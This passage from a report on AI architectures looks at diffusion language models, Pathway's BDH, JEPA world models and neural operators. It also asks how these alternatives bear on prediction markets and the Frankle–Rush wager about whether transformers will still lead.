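| How the rules treat the closed leader | Model that decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| It qualifies, and the count is essential | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| It qualifies, and a confirmed share is enough | The same, if the developer describes the design | Yes for a looped transformer with softmax attention throughout |
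| It doesn't qualify | An open hybrid like Kimi K3 | Depends on the meaning of "primarily" |
| It doesn't qualify | An open model like DeepSeek-V4 | Yes |

Under the reading in the first row, the market would resolve No today. It would also resolve No at the end of 2029 if the leading system's developer kept the parameter count secret, even if every leading system were an ordinary transformer.

More details could come out before then. OpenAI has promised more information about Astra's architecture, and a company has less reason to keep a model's design secret once the model has fallen behind. But the market is about whichever system leads on 31 December 2029, and that system may be only weeks old. Details that emerge a year or two later would come too late to resolve the market, unless ThanhDo waits for them.

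## Gemini Diffusion and LLaDA: transformers that do not predict the next token

ThanhDo's definition of an LLM covers both a network's architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations that computes its output) and its training objective (the quantity that training minimizes). Kimi K3 may not fit the definition because of its architecture, whereas diffusion language models may not fit because of their objective. Most of them are ordinary transformers trained to restore damaged text instead of predicting the next token.

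### The two objectives

A next-token model learns by minimizing

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given only the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30.

In masked diffusion, the training software draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token behind a mask with probability t. The model sees the damaged text z and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the objective as

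L = −E[ (1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | z) ]

The sum covers only the masked positions, and E is the average over many texts, values of t and random masks. The factor 1/t compensates for differences in the number of masked tokens. In a 1,000-token text, about 250 tokens are masked when t is 0.25, each weighted by 4, and about 500 when t is 0.5, each weighted by 2.

BERT also learned by filling in masked words, but with a fixed share of masks. Because t can take any value up to 1, a diffusion model also trains on texts that are almost entirely masked, so it learns to generate text starting from only masks.

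LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues trained this way, is a standard transformer without the mask that hides later tokens, so each position can attend to the text both before and after it.

### Writing in several passes

At the start of an answer, every position holds a mask. On each pass, the model predicts all the masked tokens, and the software keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again. Suppose a user asks for a sentence about where a fictional singer was born, and the answer has seven tokens, including the full stop.

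1. The model gives high probabilities to "She was born in" and the full stop, so the software keeps these five tokens.
2. For the city, New York and Los Angeles come out equally likely. The software keeps only "Los".
3. With "Los" in place, the model fills in "Angeles".

This takes three passes, while a next-token model would need seven. Keeping both city tokens on the second pass would have saved another pass. But the model picks the tokens in each pass independently of one another, so half the time the result would be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Fewer passes make the model faster but cause more such errors.

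Fewer passes save time because a GPU serving a single user spends most of each pass fetching weights from memory. Once it has them, it can process many positions in little extra time. Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, a next-token model. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), a DiffusionGemma pass over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time as a Gemma 4 pass that produces a single token.

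The first LLaDA could not use a KV cache, because each token's keys and values change whenever the text around it changes. DiffusionGemma writes blocks of 256 tokens from left to right and caches each finished block. A block takes about 12 passes to write and one more to store, or roughly 20 tokens per pass.

DiffusionGemma also starts from random tokens instead of masks, and it can replace any token until the block is finished. In one example, the models had to answer an arithmetic problem before showing their working. Gemma 4 began with −1 and had to add a correction at the end. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but it replaced this with the correct answer, −25, and finished after five passes.

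### LLaDA, Gemini Diffusion and Mercury

Researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group published LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, in February 2025. It was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and scored 65.9 on MMLU, against 65.4 for Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and LLaMA3 scored 57.6. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a new model of the same size as LLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens, that scored 21.6 points higher on BBH.

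Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a speed of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, four to five times that of Google's most powerful public model at the time. The programmer Simon Willison saw 857 tokens per second when he asked it to build a chat app. Its quality was that of a small model. Gemini Diffusion scored 89.6% on the programming test HumanEval, according to The Decoder, compared with 90.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models.

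The start-up Inception Labs had released its first Mercury model a few months earlier. Mercury 2, which followed in February 2026, can reason before it answers. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, the company says the model generates 1,009 tokens per second and has a total response time of 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash.

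Ant Group built the largest of these models with a published size by converting Ling-flash-2.0, a next-token model with 100 billion parameters (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *LLaDA2.0*). The researchers widened the block from one token to 4,096 in steps, trained the model at that width, and then narrowed the block again. The model's successor can also edit tokens it has already filled in. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a fast mode that writes 5.9 tokens per pass and averages 72.3 on 33 tests, and a careful mode that writes 3.6 tokens per pass and averages 73.5. The fast mode reached 892 tokens per second on one programming test.

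*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares several of these systems, all but LLaDA2.1 with written reasoning switched on.

| | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, next-token mode | Gemma 4 | LLaDA2.1-flash | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 79.4 |
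| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 375 | 600 |

The speeds are only roughly comparable. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 ran on one GPU, LLaDA2.1 ran on eight newer GPUs, and Google measured Mercury 2 through its public interface. Gemma 4's speed includes the gain from speculative decoding.

Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 in mathematics and programming, so diffusion can compete with a mid-sized next-token model. But the best models are far ahead of Mercury 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 95.6 on GPQA Diamond, about 20 points more than Mercury 2, and Sonnet is not Anthropic's strongest line. No leading general system is known to use diffusion. Google treats the method as experimental, and its launch post, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), still presents the ordinary Gemma 4 as the standard for high-quality output.

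### Comparisons at equal compute or from equal weights

The gap to the leaders is weak evidence about the training objective, because nobody is known to have trained a diffusion model with a leading company's budget. Nie and colleagues ran a fairer test for the first LLaDA, training next-token models on the same data and comparing the two kinds at equal computation, up to 10²³ operations. At a billion parameters, the architecture and all other settings were also the same. The two kinds did about equally well across six tasks. Diffusion improved faster on MMLU and school mathematics but did worse on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, though that gap narrowed as the models grew.

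An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as next-token training to reach the same likelihood, the probability a model assigns to unseen text. Nie and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on that figure. Likelihood is an indirect measure of how well a model does tasks, and the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the quantity that next-token training measures exactly, so a diffusion model may be better than its loss suggests. Still, a factor of 16 is large, and the test on six tasks shows only that diffusion can perform about as well, not that it is better in general.

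The largest recent model to use diffusion from the start did fall behind one that predicts the next token. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, trained a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters on 23.5 trillion tokens and compared it with a Qwen3 model of the same size. Before instruction tuning, Qwen3 won on 14 of 15 tests. Some differences were small, such as 52.4 against 50.0 on HumanEval, but on LiveCodeBench Qwen3 scored 49.2 and the diffusion model 31.9. Qwen3 had the advantage of training on more tokens, 36 trillion, and its data also differed.

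Token counts are also not directly comparable between the two objectives, because a next-token model makes a prediction at every position, while a diffusion model makes one only at masked positions, on average half of them. This may be why diffusion seems to need more text as models grow. A formula that Zhu and colleagues fitted to small models implies that a developer with 100 times as much computation should use about 11.2 times as many training tokens, compared with 9.6 times in an earlier fit for next-token mixture-of-experts models. The difference is modest, and the two fits come from different experiments.

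Converting a next-token model into a diffusion model allows another kind of comparison, because both models start from the same weights. LLaDA2.0 averaged 73.2 on the tests chosen by Bie and colleagues, slightly above Ling-flash-2.0's 72.2. It scored lower mainly on knowledge, with 62.0 against 67.1 on GPQA. The conversion involved a lot of extra training, which could have raised LLaDA2.0's scores by itself.

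DiffusionGemma scored lower than Gemma 4 on all 20 tests in its report. Because the model can still generate one token at a time, the effect of retraining can be separated from the effect of parallel generation. On AIME 2026, retraining lowered the score from 88.3 to 84.2, and switching to parallel generation lowered it to 69.1. In programming, most of the loss came from retraining. Google's team used less than a tenth of Gemma 4's training tokens for the conversion and aimed the last phase at speed. The converted model also reasons more briefly, using about 4,000 tokens per answer compared with Gemma 4's 7,200. A conversion that was longer or less focused on speed might therefore lose less.

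### Why large providers gain less

Diffusion's speed advantage depends on how many people share a GPU. With one user, the GPU has spare computing power that diffusion can use. With many users, a next-token server can fetch the weights once and write a token for each of them, so it has little idle capacity. DiffusionGemma is then at a disadvantage because it has to process every position about 13 times. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 produced more tokens in total than DiffusionGemma when there were about 32 or more simultaneous users.

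Google had not yet optimized DiffusionGemma for many users, so the crossover point could rise. But a method that is fastest with one user per GPU is less attractive to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which serve very large numbers of people, than to someone running a model at home. These companies might still offer it at a higher price to customers who need quick answers.

### One architecture, opposite answers

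If the leading system were a larger LLaDA MoE v2, its transformer share would be 100% under both the whole-model count and the layer count, because all of its layers are transformer layers. ThanhDo's market would still resolve No, because its rules don't count a model trained by filling in masked tokens as an LLM.

Models converted from next-token prediction to diffusion are harder to classify. Google made DiffusionGemma from a finished Gemma 4, so all of its pre-training was next-token prediction, and on a literal reading it is still an LLM. The same is true of SDAR Sci, a diffusion model that other researchers made from Qwen3. It trained on 36 trillion tokens by next-token prediction and then on 1.05 trillion by diffusion, so 97% of its training was next-token prediction. However, ThanhDo's rule on distillation depends on what a model has become, since a Mamba network that imitates a transformer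 doesn't count as one. By analogy, a model that now writes by diffusion might not count as a next-token model.

| If this model led | Are most parameters in a transformer? | ThanhDo's market |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Yes | Yes |
| DiffusionGemma | Yes | Yes on a literal reading |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | Yes | No |

The boundary between the objectives is also blurry. Bie and colleagues treat an ordinary next-token model as a diffusion model with a block size of one. A developer could pre-train with blocks of two or four tokens, or with both objectives at once. Google's software for adapting DiffusionGemma already combines the objectives by adding a next-token loss to the diffusion loss. If a model learned equally from both, it would be unclear whether it is an LLM, because ThanhDo requires an LLM to learn mainly by next-token prediction.

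A converted model is unlikely to cause this dispute. Google's conversion made Gemma 4 faster but worse, and a company that converted its best model would still have the original, which would probably rank higher. The two versions of the question would clearly have different answers only if a company trained its strongest model by diffusion from the start. A diffusion model the size of Kimi K3 would have more than 90 times as many parameters as LLaDA MoE v2, and its developer would have to commit to diffusion before the most expensive part of training.

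## Pathway, AMI Labs and other attempts to replace language models

Diffusion models like LLaDA keep the transformer but change what it learns to predict. Several start-ups want to move further away from today's language models. Pathway, based in Palo Alto, has built a recurrent architecture inspired by the brain. AMI Labs in Paris wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves, mainly from video. Other companies are working on physics simulation or on models that keep learning after release.

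### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) introduced Pathway's architecture, BDH. A BDH model is a population of artificial neurons whose connections change as it reads. The rule for these changes comes from Donald Hebb's 1949 theory of learning in the brain. If one neuron is active just before another, the connection between them gets stronger. In BDH, the connection's strength grows by the product of the two activities, so activities of 0.8 and 0.5 add 0.4.

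Mathematically, this is almost the same as plain linear attention, and BDH has no softmax attention.

A table of all connections among 32,768 neurons would have over a billion entries. The version for GPUs therefore keeps a compressed memory of 32,768 × 256 numbers in each layer. A model of this size has about 25 million parameters, nearly all of them in three matrices. For each token, a layer takes these steps:

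1. It uses the first matrix to compress the previous layer's output to 256 numbers.
2. It uses the second matrix to expand them to 32,768 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and adds the result to a running list of activities, x.
3. It reads its memory with x as the query, which returns 256 numbers.
4. It expands these with the third matrix, again removes negative numbers, and multiplies the result by x, so only neurons already active in x can be active in the output.
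5. It stores the vector from step 1 in memory, with x as the key.

BDH has no delta rule, so unlike K3's linear layers, it can't correct an individual outdated value. But its keys have 32,768 numbers instead of K3's 128, and only about 5% of those numbers are above zero. If two tokens' keys each had 1,600 positive numbers in random positions, only about 80 of those positions would overlap. A query for one token would retrieve little of what the layer had stored under the other.

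With ten layers, the memory holds 84 million numbers, more than three times the number of weights, but the memory doesn't count toward the parameter total.

In tests on language and translation, BDH performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers with the same training data and number of parameters, from 10 million to a billion. But GPT-2 is a 2019 design, and the models had equal parameters but not equal computation. All layers of BDH share the same three matrices, as in a looped transformer, so a ten-layer model can use each weight ten times per token.

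### BDH-CQ and the ARC puzzles

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, August 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter system built on this architecture and tests it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input has two panels, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both.

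BDH-CQ first reads the examples into its memory, S. It then turns the new grid into a set of internal numbers, H, and improves them by applying the same function F repeatedly:

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

After a set number of rounds, it converts H into the answer. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the system writes no intermediate reasoning. It solved 21% of the puzzles at the lowest of three effort levels, 27% at the middle one and 29.5% at the highest (118 of 400, with two attempts allowed for each puzzle).

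At this level, a puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on one GPU, which costs $0.0007 at $3 per GPU-hour. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, solved 34.2% on its low setting at $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times as much. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to about 11.

The ratio compares different kinds of cost, since Pathway's figure is the price of renting a GPU, while OpenAI's price also has to cover its other expenses and any profit. *BDH-CQ* also lists a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for a run with the same score. At that cost, Luna would be only about three times as expensive as BDH-CQ.

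More importantly, Luna is a general language model, whereas Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, including the official training set and a collection of artificial puzzles. A specialized program is often cheaper than a general one. A better test of the architecture would compare it with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles.

The result does show that a recurrent model can learn a new rule from a few examples without written reasoning or further training. Two earlier small solvers, HRM and TRM, trained on the examples of each test puzzle and cost $1.48 and $1.76 per puzzle. In separate tests, BDH-CQ applied new colour codes correctly in all 96 cases, including those with eight colours.

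It generalized unevenly. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it sorted five bars by height almost every time, but it got only 8 of 24 answers right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding an example with eight bars raised its score on another set of eight-bar puzzles from 0 to 13 out of 24.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of general ability, because the puzzles need almost no factual knowledge or language. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* notes that many models have scored much higher on this test.

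The people who checked the result also had ties to Pathway, which makes their checks less independent than they sound, though it doesn't make the score wrong. The auditors came from other institutions but are co-authors of the paper, and they had no access to the model's weights. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, told Live Science that he had replicated the score himself. Rzeczpospolita's *Więcej inteligencji za mniej. Polacy stworzyli model, która może zmienić wyścig AI* links him to Pathway's group of advisers.

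### How far Pathway has to go

Kimi K3 has about 18,500 times as many parameters as BDH-CQ. Engdahl and colleagues write that in early experiments, models with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters improved steadily with size, as transformers do, but they give no scores for those models. Pathway plans to build a full language model on the architecture. It has raised $30 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Rzeczpospolita, and will spend most of it on computing power and training larger models.

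BERT came 16 months after the transformer, and GPT-3 came 35 months after it. To keep the same pace, BDH would have to lead a broad range of language tests by January 2027 and produce an equivalent of GPT-3 by August 2028. That would leave some time before the end of 2029, but BDH's puzzle solver, with 150 million parameters, is far behind what the transformer had achieved at a similar age.

If a BDH model became the leading system, ThanhDo's market would probably resolve No. Pathway calls the architecture "post-Transformer", and the published design has no softmax layers, which makes it 0% transformer under the layer count. BDH-CQ is harder to check because Pathway keeps its dimensions and exact update rules secret.

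### Predicting a representation

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. He wants to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action.

In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model predicts a shorter description of the next video frame instead of every pixel. The description can leave out details that nobody can predict or needs to know, such as the exact positions of leaves on a tree moving in the wind. A model that predicted every pixel would use much of its computation on those details.

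Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small and unusually simple example, with LeCun as a co-author. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers z, called a representation. A predictor takes z and an action and estimates the representation of the next frame. Training minimizes

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

where ẑ is the predicted representation of the next frame and z is the one that the encoder actually produces for it.

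The first term alone would allow a useless solution. If the encoder mapped every frame to (0, 0), the predictor could always output (0, 0) with no error. The second term, R, prevents this collapse by penalizing representations unless they are spread out like a bell curve in every direction. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and compares it with the predicted results of many action sequences. Suppose the representation is a robot hand's horizontal and vertical position, and the goal is (4, 0). A plan predicted to end at (3, 1) has a squared distance from the goal of 1² + 1² = 2, while one predicted to end at (1, 0) has a squared distance of 3² = 9. The system chooses the first plan, carries out its first few actions, and then takes a new observation and plans again, because prediction errors add up over longer sequences.

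LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. In a simulated block-pushing task, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA model that also learned directly from pixels. It planned up to 48 times as fast as world models built on large pre-trained image networks. These results on narrow control tasks show that the method works, but not that it could lead to a general system.

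Larger JEPA models can control real robots. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could then plan movements for robot arms without training on the specific tasks. VL-JEPA, which LeCun and future AMI employees published in December 2025, works with images and text. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it matches the best 2-billion-parameter vision-language models on visual understanding, while using 1.6 billion parameters and 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

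AMI Labs is at an early stage. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that it raised $1.03 billion in its first round, at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would start with fundamental research and not to expect a product within months. In September 2026 another executive said AMI was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

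### World models made of transformers

JEPA is a training method that researchers usually apply to transformers. LeWorldModel's encoder is a transformer with about 5 million parameters, and its predictor is another with about 10 million. All the models in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) are transformers too, with up to a billion parameters in the encoder and 22 million in the predictor.

Other world models also use transformers. In September 2026, computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, released a model that handles text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls it a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer".

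So even if LeCun is right about language models, the leading system could still consist entirely of transformers. In that case, ThanhDo's market would resolve No, because a model that mainly predicts representations of video doesn't count as an LLM, but the answer to this report's broader question would be Yes. The same would be true if the leading system were a diffusion model like LLaDA MoE v2.

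### Neural operators for physics

Accelerated Understanding, founded by the Caltech professor Anima Anandkumar and the engineer Benedikt Jenik, does not use transformers. In August 2026 it unveiled a physics model that uses neural operators, a technique Anandkumar helped develop.

An ordinary network turns one list of numbers into another. A neural operator learns to turn one function into another, such as the temperature at every point of a chip now into the temperature at every point a second later. A typical layer computes

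u(x) = σ( W v(x) + ∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy )

Here v(y) is the input at point y, and u(x) is the output at point x. The trained function κ sets how strongly one point influences another, W is a trained matrix, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over grid points. The same weights therefore work on a grid of 100 points or 1,000, with each point counting a tenth as much on the finer grid.

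Like attention, this sum combines information from many positions. But in this form κ depends only on where the points are, whereas attention compares what the tokens contain.

NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model* reports that the model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about 5 million times as many as the flagship models of Anthropic and Google usually accept. This comparison is weak evidence about intelligence, because a temperature reading is not equivalent to a word. A single cubic grid with 10,000 points per side and five measurements per point would contain 5 trillion numbers.

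The company promises one model for chip design, robotics, extreme weather and geological data, and plans to sell it to businesses first. Some earlier evidence supports the approach. iFeng's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026) reports that Anandkumar's team had matched the accuracy of conventional weather forecasting methods.

The founders also turned down an offer to lead Project Prometheus, with more than $2 billion in planned funding from Jeff Bezos and other investors. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026.

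The company did not build its model to understand language, so the model is unlikely to become the best general-purpose system on its own. It could matter as a component of one.

### Core Automation and other new laboratories

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pre-training for Google's Gemini. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is developing new learning algorithms and architectures meant to scale better than transformers. Tworek also wants models that need 100 times less data, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

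Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that the company raised $100 million in its first round at a $1 billion valuation, and was in talks in May to raise more at around $4 billion. The company has publicly described its goals but not a working model.

Tworek's main complaint is that models stop learning once they are in use. A model can learn from its current context, but it loses that knowledge when the context ends. Developers can train the weights further, but this takes a lot of data and can damage what the model has already learned. Tworek wants an architecture with a built-in way of learning.

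Anil complains that transformers lack depth. A transformer has perhaps a hundred layers, so it has to write out its reasoning token by token to get more steps of computation for a hard problem. But Sina's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that both founders say the next architecture need not abandon the transformer completely. If they succeed by extending the transformer, their model could still count as one.

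Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million, may go further and replace gradient descent as the training method. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, now runs Adaption Labs, which also works on models that adapt more cheaply. She told Fortune (2026) that most developers won't quadruple the size of their models each year, because the architecture is showing "saturation".

### Do language models lack something essential?

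The sceptics point out that people learn much faster than AI systems. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of its writer, who learned to drive in 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far as a learner averaging 30 miles per hour would go in that time. The sceptics conclude that a system that needs so much more experience must lack something human minds have, such as a good model of cause and effect, and that a larger version would lack it too.

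However, Waymo's system is not a language model, so the example points to a weakness of neural networks in general. The proposed replacements share this weakness. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, which would take a person 114 years to watch without a break. People also start with abilities that evolution gave them, so 50 hours isn't all of their training.

The usual reply is that larger and better-trained language models keep improving, and there is little hard evidence that this will stop soon. Developers have also worked around supposed limits while keeping the transformer, for example by using written reasoning and loops to make up for limited depth. Past progress doesn't prove that they will get past the next limit, and nobody has yet shown a reliable way for a large model to keep learning from its users.

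Even if the sceptics are right that language models lack an essential ability, a language model could still be the best system available in 2029. To displace them, an alternative would have to overtake the best language model within about three years, and no developer of an alternative has yet published a general model close to the frontier.

### A language model beside another network

A developer could also keep the language model and add a world model or planner. The table shows how large the other parts must be to exceed 25% and 50% of all parameters, for language models of three sizes.

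| Size of the language model | Other parts pass 25% above | Other parts pass 50% above |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion, like Qwen3.6-27B | 9 billion | 27 billion |
| 230 billion, like MiniMax M2 | 77 billion | 230 billion |
| 1.6 trillion, like DeepSeek V4-Pro | 533 billion | 1.6 trillion |

The largest V-JEPA 2 model has about 1.02 billion parameters. If it were combined with V4-Pro, it would make up 0.06% of the system's parameters, and it would have to grow about 520-fold to pass 25% and 1,570-fold to pass 50%. If it were combined with the 27-billion-parameter model instead, it would have to grow only about ninefold to pass 25%. A combined system is therefore much more likely to fail the test if its developer uses a small language model mainly to communicate with people and leaves most of the work to the other network.

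Several smaller additions can also combine to bring a language model's share of the weights below a threshold. Suppose a developer combines a 1.6-trillion-parameter language model with a 400-billion-parameter JEPA world model made of transformers and a 200-billion-parameter neural operator. The language model then holds 73% of the weights, just under ThanhDo's 75% threshold, though neither addition alone would have been enough. But transformers hold 91%, so the answer to the broader question is still Yes.

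A component's share of a system's computation can differ greatly from its share of the weights. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token. If a 200-billion-parameter world model ran all its weights once for every token that V4-Pro processed, it would do about 80% of the computation with 11% of the weights. A planner that tested a thousand action sequences would do even more computation without raising its share of the weights.

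The answer also depends on which models count as part of the same system. If a language model sent a question to a physics simulator run by another company, the simulator would be more like an outside tool, and its weights would probably not count. If one company sold the two as a single system, both would count under ThanhDo's rules.

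## Bets and prediction markets on the transformer's future

The best-known bet on the transformer comes due on 1 January 2027, three years before the date in ThanhDo's market. Jonathan Frankle, later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, that transformers would still lead language benchmarks on that day. Forecasters have since given odds on this bet and on several similar questions. Their odds vary widely, partly because the questions cover different dates and define a transformer differently.

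### The Frankle–Rush wager

According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that a "Transformer-like model" will hold the top position in most benchmarked language tasks. Rush explained his side of the bet in the CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022). He had become interested in S4, an early state-space model that did well on several tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that the core design had hardly changed. He doubted that attention was special, saying that transformers are the design that runs fastest on current hardware and that it would be a real coincidence if they were also the smartest.

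Even so, Rush already expected to lose the bet. He said developers of very large models have to collect chips and build software years ahead, so they avoid major changes even when a better design may exist. He also described a loop in which chip makers build for the transformer because it works, which makes alternatives harder to explore. The host, Chris Potts, suggested that cheaper training would allow more experiments, and Rush agreed.

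On the podcast *Gradient Dissent*, Jonathan Frankle said that self-attention seemed fundamental, though he couldn't say why, and that nothing had replaced it despite many attempts. He added that attention took little compute compared with the feed-forward layers. That was true for the short texts of the time, but it isn't for texts of a million tokens.

Jonathan Frankle called the idea that something would suddenly overtake the transformer "ahistorical" in Unsupervised Learning's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures* (2024), according to a summary on Tubegraph. He said that good architectures take about a generation to find and that science makes big leaps followed by periods of consolidation. But he also said it was unclear whether transformers are fundamentally better than LSTMs or just received more of the field's effort.

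The status of hybrids is unsettled. A Manifold trader asked about Jamba, which combines transformer and Mamba layers, and got no ruling. Another trader complained that the wager's page contains no details. A third reported asking Rush, who apparently accepts a mixture-of-experts model as long as its experts are transformers. Rush was unsure about a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

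With less than four weeks left, Frankle will very probably win. The best models are proprietary, and nothing public suggests that any of them has abandoned the transformer. GPT-6 Astra is probably a looped transformer, which should count as "Transformer-like" on any reasonable reading. The dispute over hybrids would matter only if a leading company revealed that its best model uses mostly linear layers.

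### What forecasters say

Metaculus and Manifold both host forecasts on the wager. On Metaculus, where the question is called *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art ...?* (2024), users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Manifold has a market on the same outcome.

Other questions set different tests:

- Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020) asked about language modelling in December 2025.
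- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves No only after a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers. SOTA means state of the art, and close calls count as Yes.
- Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* is one of several questions from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It asks whether the best system will still be recognizable as an improved version of Meta's Llama models.
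- Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* asks whether that model will have a "transformer-like architecture".
- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* covers images and time series as well as language.
- Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a new design that clearly improves on earlier LLMs in some respect and roughly matches them at most tasks.

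The table gives the chance of a Yes in the month shown.

| Question | Site | Date asked about | Chance of Yes | Month of price | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-derived designs lead language modelling | Metaculus | December 2025 | 94% | November 2025 | 66 |
| No shift as large as the last one | Manifold | Start of 2026 | 97% | December 2025 | 70 |
| Frankle–Rush wager | Metaculus | January 2027 | 98% | November 2025 | 19 |
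| Frankle–Rush wager | Manifold | January 2027 | 64% | April 2026 | 129 |
| Carlini's question | Manifold | January 2027 | 80% | November 2025 | 4 |
| Carlini's question | Manifold | January 2030 | 52% | November 2025 | 4 |
| Significant new architecture | Manifold | End of 2026 | 28% | May 2026 | 22 |
| Best multimodal model is transformer-like | Manifold | End of 2027 | 63% | October 2025 | 10 |
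| Transformers lose their dominance | Manifold | End of 2027 | 15% | April 2026 | 6 |
| First artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a transformer | Manifold | When AGI arrives | 44% | February 2026 | not shown |
| LLMs hold at least 75% of the parameters | Manifold | End of 2029 | 50% | September 2025 | 6 |

The Metaculus question about December 2025 was due to resolve on December 1. The evidence favored Yes. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which is transformer-based according to its model card, and no other kind of design was leading.

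### Why the prices differ

Forecasts of no change rise as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. The wager question, which will_aldred and elifland wrote for Metaculus, rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in 2025 and then to 98%. Over about the same period, the Metaculus question about December 2025 rose from 85% to 94%. These forecasters had expected faster change than occurred. But both questions depend on the same few years of progress, so their errors are not independent evidence of a general bias.

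The gap between 98% on Metaculus and 64% on Manifold probably arose partly because traders were unsure how Frankle and Rush would treat hybrids. A trader certain of Yes could have bought at 64% on Manifold and made a 56% profit in under nine months, but that doubt probably kept some traders away. A Metaculus forecaster who ignores it risks only points. Timing can't explain the gap, because Manifold's price is the later one, with less time left for an upset. A lack of traders can't explain it either, since 129 people had bet on Manifold.

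Some other prices rest on very little trading. By September 2025, people had traded only 191 units of play money on ThanhDo's question, while Manifold was giving each new user 1,000. A single newcomer could therefore have moved the price a long way. The price had risen from 47% in July to 50% as people traded another 20 units. People had traded 72 units on Carlini's question. Manifold's market on the first AGI fell from 51% to 44% within about three weeks, though its rules stayed the same.

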